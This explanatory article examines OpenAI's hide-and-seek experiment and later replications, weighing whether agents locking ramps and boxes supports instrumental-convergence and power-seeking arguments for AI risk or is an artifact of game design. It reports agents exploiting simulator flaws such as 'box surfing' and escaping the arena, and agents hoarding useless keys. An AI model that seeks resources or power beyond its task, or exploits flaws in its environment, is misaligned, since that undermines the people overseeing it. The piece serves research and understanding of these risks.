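# Emergent tool use and resource control in open-ended multi-agent training environments

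## Resource control, instrumental goals and the two readings of the evidence

Emergent tool use is the use of objects by artificial agents that learned it in training, without being programmed to do it or rewarded for touching the objects. Researchers have seen it most clearly in multi-agent training environments, which are simulated worlds where several agents learn at once by trial and error and each one's success depends partly on what the others do. Some of these environments are open-ended, meaning that the problems keep changing during training, either because the designers generate new games or because the agents' own improvement makes old solutions fail. Agents in such worlds have learned to lock objects away from rivals, stand over objects, take them and shut rivals out. These are all forms of resource control, which is any behaviour that determines who can use an object, a place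 or a supply.

The best-known case is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019), in which two teams of agents were trained to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build forts and lock the ramps. Two years later, DeepMind trained agents on a very large range of games in a simulated world called XLand. Writers on AI risk have since cited the hide-and-seek result as a small, early example of behavior they expect from more capable systems. They expect agents with many different goals to gather and secure resources, because resources help with most goals. Others think the result is specific to hide-and-seek.

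### How trial and error teaches an agent to use a box

These agents learn through reinforcement learning, which a toy game much smaller than OpenAI's can illustrate. A hider and a seeker stand in two rooms joined by an open doorway, with one box. The game lasts ten steps. At each step, the hider scores +1 if it is out of the seeker's sight and −1 if it is in view, and the seeker scores the reverse. One complete game is an *episode*, and the score at each step is the *reward*. The hider's *policy* is the rule, held in a neural network, that chooses an action based on what the hider observes.

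The network's numbers start out random, so the hider moves randomly. After each batch of episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make actions with better-than-usual results more likely. Nobody tells the hider what a box is for. If it happens to bump the box into the doorway in an early episode and gets better results than usual, pushing the box becomes slightly more likely, and these small changes add up over millions of episodes.

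"Better" needs a measure, since an action can pay off many steps later. The usual one is the *discounted return*, which adds up the rewards that follow and counts later ones for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ⁹r₉

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the hider can either run to a far corner or block the doorway with the box. If it runs, it stays out of sight for three steps until the seeker arrives, then is in view for seven. If it blocks the doorway, it spends three steps in view pushing the box into place, then seven safe behind it. Without discounting (γ = 1), running returns −4 and blocking returns +4. With γ = 0.9, running returns about −1.1 and blocking about +1.1. With γ = 0.5, running returns about +1.5 and blocking about −1.5. The rules and rewards are the same in every case. The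 hider learns to control the box only if later steps count enough toward the return, which in this game requires a discount factor above a threshold a little under 0.84.

The box is not part of the reward, so an agent secures it only because doing so helps it reach another goal. This makes securing the box an *instrumental goal*. The same holds in the real experiment. OpenAI's *emergent tool use* page reports that there were "no direct incentives for agents to interact with objects or to explore".

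So far the seeker has not been learning. In *self-play* it learns too, because each agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Once the hider reliably blocks the doorway, a seeker that walks towards it earns nothing and has a new problem to solve. If the seeker finds another way in, the hider's solution stops working and the hider has a new problem in turn. An *autocurriculum* is a sequence of problems like this, which learning agents create for one another by adapting. Baker and colleagues found evidence of six phases of strategy in their game, each of which put new pressure on the other team.

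An autocurriculum strengthens whatever works against an agent's current opponents. The resulting behaviour is adapted to a particular rival in a particular environment, and it may or may not work against other opponents or in other environments.

### Why resources might help with almost any goal

The idea that agents with unrelated goals would want some of the same things predates these experiments. Steve Omohundro made the observation in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it into the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes the thesis as the claim that some subgoals are useful for achieving almost any final goal. It illustrates this with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. A coffee-fetching robot has a reason to stay switched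 on even though nobody gave it a goal of survival.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives Bostrom's list of instrumental subgoals as staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. Controlling resources widens the set of outcomes an agent can bring about, which makes it more likely that the set includes one the agent ranks highly. Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking". Bostrom applied the argument even to goals that look easy to satisfy. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips might finish the job and then go on acquiring resources to keep checking that there really are 32, since every check raises its confidence a little and nothing in the goal makes it stop.

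Carlsmith says power helps with objectives almost by definition, but he treats the claim that a given trained agent will seek power as empirical. His version of that claim covers systems that plan, understand their situation well enough to see where power would help, and already pursue objectives their designers didn't intend. He allows that training might produce a planner that never considers power-seeking plans, though he thinks this would be delicate to achieve. Some theorems address the step from incentive to behaviour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) summarises a result that in fully observable environments most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends this kind of result to trained agents under simplifying assumptions.

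Whether an agent seeks a resource also depends on how hard it is to get. Carlsmith observes that few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street for a billion-dollar cheque. In a simulated world, the designers set the difficulty.

### Four behaviours that are easy to run together

"Acquiring resources" is a loose description of what agents in these environments do. At least four different behaviours go under it.

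| Behaviour | What the agent does | Example | Does it pay with no rival present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Makes an object unusable for a rival without using it itself | A hider locks a ramp that it has no need to climb | No |
| Guarding | Stays with an object it needs so that a rival can't take it | An agent that scores for having a ball nearby stands over the ball while a rival circles | No |
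| Exclusion | Keeps rivals out of an area or away from a supply | Hiders push boxes across the doorways of their room | No |
| Hoarding | Collects more of something than the task can use | An agent goes on picking up keys when it already has more than there are boxes to open | At most as insurance against a later shortage |

The last column shows why the distinctions matter. Bostrom's argument is about resources that serve the agent's own ends, whatever those are, and money or computing power would serve them even if there were no other agents. Denying a resource to others only helps when there is an adversary. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that the ramps aren't obviously useful to the hiders. Hiders have an incentive to lock them up or remove them from the environment because seekers can use them to get past the hiders' defences. An agent that would be just as satisfied if an object were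 destroyed isn't accumulating it. Carlsmith adds that the same dynamic could matter in a conflict between people and AI systems. That seems right, but the evidence then bears on what an agent does to an adversary, and much less on what an agent with a harmless task and no adversary would do.

Hoarding, by contrast, needs no rival. It looks most like acquisition for its own sake, and it is the hardest behaviour to attribute to good planning because the surplus, by definition, does not help with the task.

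### The convergence reading

On the convergence reading, the learned behaviours are early evidence of *convergent acquisition*, the tendency of agents with many different goals to gather or secure resources. Carlsmith gives the fullest statement of this reading. He describes hide-and-seek as a case of rudimentary AI systems "discovering" (his quotation marks) the usefulness of resource acquisition. The teams learned strategies that depended on controlling the blocks and ramps, although nobody rewarded them for handling either. In his explanation, what the agents do with these objects makes a large difference to the reward signal, so the objects are in that sense resources, and both teams have an incentive to control them. The reading depends mainly on his further claim that the same dynamic seems likely in far more complex settings and with more sophisticated systems, since control of money,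 energy, infrastructure, skilled labour and social influence would help with a very wide variety of objectives.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) treat it as settled that agents trained by reinforcement learning have "already developed instrumental goals". Their example is the hiders' shelters, which nobody rewarded the hiders for building, and they say that using tools made the hiders more powerful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook chapter, uses hide-and-seek to illustrate a tendency to "keep your options open" that AI systems supposedly show already. Hide-and-seek is an awkward fit for this idea, because a hider that has walled itself into a corner has fewer places to go than before. The shelter limits the seeker's options, and a theory that agents preserve their own flexibility doesn't obviously predict that.

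Ngo and colleagues propose a mechanism that fits trial-and-error learners better than Carlsmith's argument about planning. Many real tasks require acquiring resources. If a system trains on a wide range of such tasks, acquiring resources is repeatedly associated with reward, and training may reinforce it as a goal in its own right. They add that whatever contributes to reward across many training tasks will probably be useful after training too, for much the same reasons. Their evidence for power-seeking is theoretical work and experiments on language models. They cite XLand as a sign that AI systems are becoming more general, not as evidence of power-seeking.

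The convergence reading is strongest when it rests on the agents' incentives and makes no claims about their minds. The reward was not tied to any object, yet two teams with opposed objectives both came to contest the same few objects. Since the agents weren't sophisticated, the structure of the situation must have produced most of this behaviour. The argument is that if structure is enough to produce it in simple agents, better agents in a world full of useful things should show more of it.

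### The artifact reading

On the artifact reading, these observations are all accurate, but the behaviours result from each game's rules, rewards and affordances (the actions an environment makes possible) and provide little evidence about anything beyond the game. Sceptics in AI-safety discussion forums have made a version of this argument against Carlsmith in particular.

The designers of hide-and-seek put a small number of movable objects in a confined space, penalised agents that strayed too far outside it, and gave agents an action that fixes an object in place. One team received +1 whenever the other received −1, so hurting the rival was rewarded exactly as much as helping oneself. Control of the objects was therefore useful and within easy reach, a situation Carlsmith compares to a cheque lying across the street. Agents that have a lock action and search for reward over millions of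 episodes will sooner or later lock something at a useful moment, and the algorithm will strengthen that behaviour. A chess program captures queens because doing so helps it win, which doesn't show that intelligent systems want to capture queens, and the locking likewise doesn't show that they want resources.

The order of events also fits this explanation. By Carlsmith's own account, the hiders took control of the ramp after the seekers had learned to use it to get in. An agent that gathered things because they are generally useful would have had a reason to take the ramp sooner. The hiders instead learned to remove a threat once it had reduced their reward. The delay counts against the idea that these agents had grasped the general usefulness of resources, but it is little evidence about what a more capable agent would do, since such an agent might foresee the seekers' move and take the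 ramp in advance.

The instrumental convergence thesis is about agents with widely different final goals, but hide-and-seek has only one goal and its negation. The teams' competition for the boxes shows that the boxes matter for visibility, which is all that either team's goal depends on.

Carlsmith concedes much of this. He calls the environment very simple and says it isn't clear how much planning to ascribe to the agents. In another footnote he says the trainers weren't trying to discourage resource-seeking. "Quite the contrary", he writes, since the set-up seems designed to test whether tool use would emerge, though he adds that he hasn't looked into the history of the experiments. One of the open questions in his larger argument is whether developers who actively train against power-seeking would succeed, and this experiment can't help answer it because nobody tried.

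The fact that the environment produced the behavior is not yet an objection to the convergence reading, because its holders say the same thing. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "the environment can make power acquisition instrumentally rational", and Carlsmith's case for the real world rests on the claim that it is an environment of this sort. Both sides therefore agree that hide-and-seek rewarded control of the boxes, but they disagree about how special hide-and-seek is. It is a fair sample, however artificial, if most environments of any complexity reward control of resources, but not if the result required a lock action, a shortage of objects and a zero-sum score. Researchers would need to test other environments, and versions of hide-and-seek with parts removed, because studying the finished agents cannot answer this question.

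### Four questions to put to the evidence

1. Does the behaviour appear under many different objectives? This is the thesis itself, turned into a test. One game can't pass it, and neither can many games if they all score the same kind of contest.

2. Does it appear when the environment neither supplies a purpose-made means nor rewards possession? A lock action is a purpose-made means of denial, and points for holding a ball are a reward for possession. An agent that improvises, for instance by shoving an object out of reach when it can't lock it, gives the artifact reading more to explain.

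3. Does it carry over to new situations? Here the tools are *transfer tests*, which check whether something learned in one task helps in another, and *zero-shot* tests, which put the agent into a new task with no further training. If denial vanishes when the map or the rival changes, the agent had learned a response to that map or that rival.

4. Does it continue when it no longer pays?

The last question is the most open to misuse, because persistence looks so much like a drive. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and others in which agents opened boxes for reward and needed one key for each box. In training there were more boxes than keys. When testing reversed this, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. An agent that calculated how many keys it needed would have stopped, but these agents had learned something closer to a habit of picking up keys, which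 had always gone together with reward in training.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intrinsification" for the process by which a means becomes an end. People learn to want money because it buys things, and some go on wanting it when there is nothing they wish to buy. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI agents could feasibly come to seek power for its own sake in the same way, if gains in power kept coinciding with reward. On that account, hoarding supports the convergence reading, because training has turned a useful subgoal into a lasting goal. But the key collectors fit the artifact reading just as well. One training set had too few keys, which produced a quirk in one policy, and nothing suggests that the behavior extends beyond keys.

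An agent that stops collecting resources is no easier to classify. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, agents acquire resources because resources help them reach their goals, so an agent that stops once collecting is useless fits the thesis. But an agent that had merely learned the rules of its game would behave the same way. The fourth question is whether an agent collects out of habit or calculation, and either answer is compatible with both readings. The answer matters in practice because an agent that collects out of habit may continue after its designers remove the incentive, whereas a calculating agent would stop.

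## How the hide-and-seek agents learned to lock away boxes and ramps

Both interpretations rely on the same behavior in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game. A hider drags a ramp to the edge of the arena, locks it there and then builds a shelter, although it has no use for the ramp itself. What this behavior shows depends on what the rules allowed and how the agents, which began by moving randomly, learned to lock the ramp.

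### The rules

Baker and colleagues built the game in a physics simulator. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a square area 18 metres wide. The area holds two ramps, three to nine boxes, and some fixed walls and rooms. At least three of the boxes are elongated, which makes them good for building walls. The program generates a new layout for every game, so the agents can't memorise a map.

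At each time step, an agent can push itself in some direction and turn, grab the nearest object, lock an object in place, or do any combination of these. A grabbed object stays attached until the agent lets go. Grabbing and locking only work on objects that are close by and in front of the agent.

Hiders and seekers have the same actions, including locking objects, but only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A hider can therefore lock a ramp and leave, and the seekers cannot move it for the rest of the game. Locking only fixes an object in place, so agents can still climb a locked ramp, and the seekers eventually learned to use locked ramps this way.

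Each agent receives numbers rather than pictures of the arena. These give the position, speed and size of everything that lies within a 135-degree cone ahead of it and isn't hidden behind something else. The agent also receives 30 distance readings taken all around its body and the amount of preparation time left.

Each game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, when the seekers can't move and nobody scores. In each step after that, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. The only other term in the score is a 10-point penalty for an agent that strays too far outside the play area.

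### One network on both sides

A single neural network with 1.6 million parameters plays every agent on both teams. Each agent runs the network with its own observations and memory, and the input includes whether the agent is a hider or a seeker. The same network therefore learns both to climb ramps as a seeker and to lock them as a hider. This sharing isn't essential for the two teams to keep adapting to each other. When Baker and colleagues gave each agent a separate network, all six stages still appeared, but training took more games.

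The agents learn through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard form of the trial-and-error learning already described. PPO keeps each change to the policy small with a clipping rule, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about a fifth at a time.

To judge whether an action did better than usual, PPO uses a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the discounted return that will follow from any situation in the game. The critic receives information about the whole arena, including whatever walls and boxes hide from the agent, while the policy receives only the agent's own limited view. The critic is used only during training.

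Baker and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.998, so a reward loses half its weight only after about 346 steps, which is longer than a whole game. An agent at the first step still gives a reward at the end of the game about 62% of its full weight.

In the standard set-up, the agents needed 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, to reach the fourth of the six stages. With many machines running games in parallel, this took 34 hours. The algorithm computed each update from 64,000 short chunks of play, and runs with 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. Baker and colleagues think the agents needed so much experience because the reward isn't directly aligned with the behaviour that eventually earns it.

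### Six stages

At first, the seekers learn to chase and the hiders learn, crudely, to run away. A hider loses points while a seeker can see it, so it benefits from anything that blocks the seeker's line of sight.

After about 25 million games, the hiders begin building shelters. During the preparation phase, they push boxes together or against existing walls and lock them in place. By the time the phase ends, they are behind a wall that the seekers can't pull apart, so chasing no longer works. The seekers take a long time to find a way in.

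After another 75 million games, the seekers learn to use ramps to get into the shelter. This is hard to discover by accident, because a seeker has to drag a ramp to the right place against the shelter, climb it and jump in before it gains anything. Once the seekers can do this, a shelter with a loose ramp nearby no longer protects the hiders.

The hiders answer after only 10 million more games. They spend part of the preparation phase dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where they will build, and locking them there. They were probably quick because they had been dragging and locking boxes for some 85 million games and only had to do the same to a different object. (The counts are approximate. By this running total ramp defence arrives at about 110 million games, while the team's separate test of training speed gives the 132.3 million mentioned above.)

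Baker and colleagues expected the progression to end here, since the hiders had apparently removed the only tool that could get a seeker over a wall. But after roughly 270 million more games, at about 380 million in total, the seekers learned a strategy the team called *box surfing*. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, gets onto the box and rides it to the shelter, where it jumps in. This works because a locked ramp can still be climbed, an agent moves by applying a force to itself whether or not it is touching the ground, and grabbing a box attaches the agent to it even when the agent is standing on top.

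Seekers can now ride any unlocked box, so in the sixth stage the hiders lock all the boxes before they build their shelter. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts this at 458 million games, or about 110 billion time steps.

### What a locked ramp is worth

If the hiders finish their shelter during the preparation phase and it holds for all 144 scored steps, each hider earns +144. If a seeker instead fetches a loose ramp, gets in after 48 scored steps and keeps a hider in view from then on, each hider earns 48 − 96 = −48. Denying the seekers the ramp is therefore worth 192 points to each hider in this example, although the reward is not based directly on ramps.

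The value of locking a ramp depends on what the seekers can do. At 50 million games no seeker could use a ramp, so the hiders in this example would have earned +144 whether the ramps were locked or loose. Locking one was worth nothing, or slightly less than nothing because it used up preparation time. At 100 million games the same lock was worth 192. The reward function was the same, but the seekers had learned to use ramps. Likewise, the hiders had no reason to lock the spare boxes until seekers began to ride them.

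### How the score reaches back into the preparation phase

A hider that locks a ramp at, say, step 40 scores nothing for the lock or during the next 55 steps. In the example, the lock doesn't affect the score until step 144, when the seeker would otherwise have come over the wall. Training has to connect the lock with points that arrive more than a hundred steps later.

Discounting doesn't prevent hiders from learning to lock ramps, because with a discount factor of 0.998, the 192 points are still worth about 142 at step 40. With a factor of 0.9, one of the values used in the previous section's toy game, they would be worth less than a thousandth of a point, and no hider would learn to lock ramps.

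The harder problem is that a great deal happens in between, and most of it has nothing to do with the ramp. PPO, as Baker and colleagues used it, deals with this by giving credit step by step. After each step it computes

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

where r is the reward at that step, γ is the discount factor and V is the critic's estimate. A positive δ means that the step left the agent better placed than the critic had expected. The credit for an action is its own δ plus the δs of the steps that follow, and each of these counts for about 0.948 times as much as the one before it. (The 0.948 is the discount factor multiplied by a second constant, 0.95, which keeps the credit from becoming too noisy.)

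After 104 steps, that weight has shrunk to about 0.004. If the critic always output zero, credit for the lock would come only from the points themselves, and the lock would receive at most about 0.15 of the 142 points.

A working critic gives the hider credit for locking a ramp immediately, even though nobody can score in that part of the game. The critic trains on some games in which a ramp happened to be out of the seekers' reach and others in which it wasn't, and its estimates become higher for the former. When the hider locks the ramp at step 40, r is zero but the estimate rises. In the idealised example it rises by about 142 points, provided the critic's earlier estimate assumed the ramp would stay loose. As locking becomes routine, the earlier estimates begin to account for it and the jump shrinks, but by then the hider has learned to lock the ramp.

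In some games the critic is the only possible source of this credit. Baker and colleagues cut the recorded play into 160-step stretches before computing the credit. Games last 240 steps, so if the stretches run end to end, the first 80 steps of every second game fall in a stretch that contains none of that game's scoring.

One experiment supports this account. The team trained agents with a critic that could see only what the agent could see. With the same amount of computation, these agents never got past the third stage. Hiders built shelters and seekers climbed into them, but the hiders didn't learn ramp defence. A hider inside its shelter usually can't see the ramps, so perhaps a critic with the same view couldn't distinguish a safe shelter from one that a seeker was about to enter. That explanation is a guess, but the result shows that denial in this game depended on how the agents learned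 as well as on what the rules rewarded.

A hider can lock a ramp while the seekers are still frozen without planning ahead. During training, the critic linked locking to its later reward, so the finished policy needs only a tendency to lock ramps during the preparation phase. The network may also represent what the seekers would otherwise do, but the locking alone doesn't show that it does. To find out, one would have to test the hider in a situation where locking no longer helps.

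### Counting locks

Besides watching games, Baker and colleagues recorded how far boxes and ramps moved, and how many the agents had locked by the end of the preparation phase and the end of the game. Since the seekers can't move during preparation, the hiders cause any changes in that phase.

The measurements fit the stages reasonably well. When the hiders learn to build, they move and lock boxes much more during preparation. When the seekers learn to use ramps, the ramps move more in the main phase. When the hiders respond to surfing, the number of boxes they lock during preparation rises again. Surfing itself shows up only as a slight increase in box movement during the main phase. Another weakness, which the team acknowledges, is that the movement figures don't include direction. A seeker dragging a ramp towards a shelter produces the same figures as one dragging it away, so identifying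 the stages still depends partly on people watching what the agents did.

The figures also show hiders dividing the work, often by each bringing their own box to the building site. Once they have learned to lock boxes to prevent box surfing, teams of two lock 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three lock 36% more. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that a larger team can do something a smaller one can't. The gain per hider is modest, though, and the third hider adds much less than the second, possibly because some arenas contain only three boxes, which one hider may be able to manage alone.

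The hiders' average reward kept falling after they learned to lock every box, a strategy called surf defence. Baker and colleagues think this is because teams of one or two hiders often run out of time. In the fullest arenas, a lone hider has 96 steps to lock nine boxes and two ramps, which is fewer than nine steps per object even if it builds nothing. One unlocked box may be enough for a seeker. Anyone who measures an agent's power by the number of objects it controls would have to explain why the hiders scored less while locking more.

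The hiders might have done even worse without locking, so their falling reward doesn't show that locking was a mistake. In a zero-sum game, a team's average reward can fall because its opponents are improving.

### Denial and protection

The hiders lock three kinds of object, for different reasons.

| Object | Locked from about | Do the hiders use it? | What the lock achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes in the shelter wall | 25 million games | Yes, as walls | Protection: seekers can't pull the wall apart, which keeps them out (exclusion) |
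| Ramps | 110 million games | No | Denial: seekers can't bring a ramp to the shelter |
| Spare boxes | 458 million games | No | Denial: seekers can't ride them |

The hiders lock the spare boxes rather than collecting them, and they drag the ramps away from the shelter to the far edge of the play area, so "hoarding" doesn't describe these behaviors well. Each game starts with a fresh arena, so an agent couldn't build up a stock across games even if it were inclined to. The reward for controlling objects is also capped. A hider that stays out of sight for the whole game gets 144 points, and locking another box adds nothing. If all the spare boxes and both ramps vanished at the start of the game, the hiders would do at least as well as they do by locking them.

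*The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that the agents found "controlling environmental resources gave them strategic advantages". Control is the right word, but the chapter leaves out the locked ramps, which are the clearest case of resource control in the experiment and the one that looks least like acquisition.

### What a single game can't show

The most basic limit is the single objective, because no number of games can show what agents with other goals would do with the boxes.

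Baker and colleagues also plot the six stages from only three independent training runs. Even if all three reached the last stage, that would be weak evidence of how reliably agents get there, because a process that succeeded in only 37% of runs would still succeed in all three about one time in twenty. More runs would reduce the uncertainty about this game, and altered versions of it add some evidence, but more runs of the same game couldn't show how common such behaviour is across environments.

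Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) later described, in *SRL*, a large-scale training system developed mainly at Tsinghua University that reached the same hide-and-seek solution as OpenAI's system up to five times faster. Their appendix follows the stages through ramp locking. Yi Wu is an author of both this paper and OpenAI's, so the replication isn't fully independent, but it makes it unlikely that the result came from some peculiarity of OpenAI's training software.

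*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from a lab called MirroS, describes a more recent experiment in which the players are pretrained AI models. They see rendered images of the arena, act by writing short programs and keep written notes from one round to the next. One hider plays one seeker, with five games to a round. In the one run the lab recorded, hiders were building shelters by round 4, and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10, or within 50 games. The lab warns against reading this as a direct comparison of learning speed, because these models learned what ramps and walls are for in their earlier training. Still, two very different kinds of learner arrived at shelters and ramps, which suggests that the game itself leads players towards them. The run offers less evidence about denial, because none of the three behaviours the lab highlights involves a hider taking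 a ramp away from a seeker.

According to Quanta Magazine, the first four stages, including ramp locking, didn't surprise the OpenAI team. If the designers could foresee ramp locking, it followed fairly directly from the rules they wrote. This fits both the artifact reading and the convergence reading, since both accept that the game's incentives produced the behaviour.

The last two stages surprised the team, and OpenAI wrote that it hadn't known its environment supported some of the strategies. Both stages depend on a flaw that lets agents push themselves even when they aren't standing on the ground. Baker and colleagues list surfing among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment's design, along with hiders leaving the arena while shielding themselves with boxes. Without the flaw, there would presumably be no surfing, and the hiders would have had no reason to lock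 the spare boxes. The locking of ramps doesn't depend on the flaw, so it is better evidence than the locking of spare boxes.

Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, raised a broader doubt in Quanta Magazine about whether projects like this one aim to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to reproduce the ability of people and higher animals to solve unfamiliar problems. Hide-and-seek trains and tests its agents in the same kind of arena, so the six stages don't resolve this question. Baker and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that the space of strategies in this environment is bounded and probably has no seventh stage.

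In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include the hide-and-seek experiment in a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that found solutions their makers hadn't expected. They conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI, and the collection does show that it turns up in many fields. But they chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how many agents trained among rivals and movable objects never learned to lock anything away, since researchers seldom write those runs up.

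## What changed when the hide-and-seek game was changed

If hiders lock ramps because of the way OpenAI built its game, then building the game differently should change what they do. Baker and colleagues trained agents on many altered versions. They removed the walls, used a fixed layout, changed who could undo a lock, put food on the floor and, in one version, had the teams compete over something other than hiding. Other researchers, at OpenAI and elsewhere, later rebuilt the game, some of them in larger arenas. Most of these researchers wanted to know what makes training succeed, and resource control was only one behavior their agents might learn, but their results still serve as rough tests of whether ramp locking is an artifact of the game's design.

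### Removing the variety

Baker and colleagues removed variety from the training arenas piece by piece, kept the batch size the same, and counted how many of the six stages still appeared.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
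| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 (boxes as movable shields) |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 (boxes as movable shields) |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

With walls, smaller teams and more uniform boxes did not change the number of stages. One hider against one seeker, with seven boxes of fixed shape, still went through all six, including locking ramps and spare boxes. Without walls, teams of one to three got only as far as locking ramps, and a lone hider never reached the ramp stages. In two of the three lone-hider versions, the hider ran away and used a box as a shield.

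Walls probably matter because they form part of a shelter that the hider doesn't have to build. In an open arena, a lone hider has to close every side with boxes and has little time to do that before the seekers start moving. If no shelter goes up, seekers have nothing to climb into and ramps are useless to both teams, which would explain why ramp locking disappeared. That supports the artifact reading to the extent that denying seekers the ramps depended first on walls or partners, then on shelters, then on seekers who could climb. It isn't a counterexample to the convergence reading, which doesn't predict that agents will secure things that are useless to everyone.

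The table doesn't show the effect of fixed starting positions alone, because the team fixed them only in a version from which the walls had already been removed. It also counts the stages that appeared at one batch size, so a version that only needed a larger batch would look like one that couldn't produce the behaviour.

### Changes that slowed learning down

Changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, which make good walls, or replacing the team's shared lock with individual locks could also drastically raise the number of games the agents needed. Baker and colleagues give no figures or explanation for either change. Perhaps individual locks prevent a hider from correcting a partner who has locked a box in the wrong place.

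The learning method also mattered, even with the rules and scoring unchanged. Small batches and a critic without a full view of the arena each kept agents from reaching ramp defence. Both kinds of run had a fixed budget, as OpenAI notes for the small batches, so agents might have reached it with longer training.

An agent won't necessarily learn to control an object just because doing so would increase its reward. The agent also has to try the behaviour by chance, and the learning algorithm has to attribute the reward to it. These requirements are less of an obstacle for more capable learners, so failures by weak learners are little evidence of how strong ones will behave.

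### Ramps that nobody can lock

If the behavior is an artifact of the game's design, the lock is the most obvious cause, since it gives agents a ready-made way to deny others the use of objects. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler arena, the *quadrant*, where agents can lock boxes but not ramps. It has one room in a corner, with one or two doors. Two boxes start inside the room, one ramp starts inside or outside it, and seekers always start outside.

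The agents went through four stages much like the first four of the full game. Hiders learned to push the boxes into the doorways and lock them. Seekers learned to drag the ramp to the outer wall of the room and climb in. The hiders then began to pull the ramp into the room during the preparation phase and seal the doors behind it. In one recorded game, one hider brought in the ramp while the other dragged a box out of a corner and passed it to its partner.

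Hiders therefore still denied seekers the ramp when they could not lock it, which is some evidence against the claim that the lock action produced this behaviour. The evidence is limited because hiders could still lock boxes, and blocking the door with locked boxes keeps seekers from the ramp almost as well as locking the ramp would. The quadrant environment also penalises agents for taking objects out of the arena, which deters hiders from removing the ramp, the other obvious way to deny it to seekers.

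At the end of such a game, the two hiders are in a sealed room with the arena's only ramp. They have no use for it, just as they have no use for the ramps they lock in the full game, though an observer who saw only the end might well call it hoarding.

Kanitscheider and Edwards (2022), in *AutoDIME*, measured how reliably this happens. Both worked at OpenAI, and Kanitscheider had worked on the original experiment. They widened the quadrant arena from 6 to 9 metres, lengthened the game from 80 steps to 160 and trained two hiders against two seekers, with at least eight runs per condition. In the baseline, the ramp and boxes started at random places. In the other conditions, a second learner, the *teacher*, chose where they started. The teacher earned reward for picking layouts from which the players could still learn, but not for ramp use itself. The teacher conditions differed in how they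 estimated what was left to learn.

| Who chose the starting places | Runs in which seekers used the ramp | Runs in which hiders took the ramp away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 60% | 25% |
| Teacher paid when a copy of the player mispredicted its actions | 60% | 36% |
| Teacher paid when two separately trained critics disagreed | 100% | 89% |
| Teacher paid when the critic's estimate was wrong | 100% | 100% |

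These figures include the runs in which little happened, which collections of surprising behaviour leave out. With random starts, hiders in six of the eight runs never learned to take the ramp away. The numbers of runs are small, but the gap between 25% and 100% is too wide to put down to luck.

The rules, the rewards and the available actions were the same in every row. Kanitscheider and Edwards attribute the baseline's failures to the size of the arena, because agents discover how to use a ramp by accident and are less likely to do so in a larger space. Their results suggest that the game's incentives favour denial and that agents learn it more often when they explore better. This fits the convergence reading, though only within this one game. An observer's impression also depends heavily on the set-up, since someone who had trained two or three agents with random starts might easily have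 concluded that hiders don't contest ramps.

*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also reports four stages, ending in ramp defence, in a quadrant game where the agents can see everything. The agents' observations include a lock flag for the ramp as well as the box, so this game is a less useful test of denial without locks.

### Rebuilding the full game

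OpenAI published the code for its environments, but not the system that trained the agents. In May 2024, someone asked on the project's page, *multi-agent-emergence-environments*, whether anyone could reproduce the training, and the question is still open. Mei and colleagues point out that OpenAI also never revealed how much computing power it used. They tried existing open-source training systems on the game, and none could handle the hundreds of thousands of steps that each update needs.

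Their own system could, using OpenAI's environment settings, network and learning parameters. At the smallest scale they tried, they used four high-end graphics processors for learning and, in one set-up, 1,920 processes to simulate games. Few university groups have such equipment, which helps explain why there are so few independent runs.

The researchers then doubled the size of the playground without lengthening the game, so hiders had further to go in the same preparation time. Hiders still learned to lock the ramps, but took almost twice as long on the same hardware. Doubling the hardware to 32 GPUs and more than 15,000 CPU cores halved the training time when the agents' networks ran on CPUs, but brought no real gain when they ran on GPUs.

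*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) reports that shelters appeared 22.7 million steps earlier than in OpenAI's experiment, with about a twentieth of the batch size. The comparison is flawed because OpenAI's figure for the first shelters is 25 million *games* of 240 steps each, or about six billion steps. A saving of 22.7 million steps would be less than half of one percent of that, and would be large only if OpenAI's 25 million were steps.

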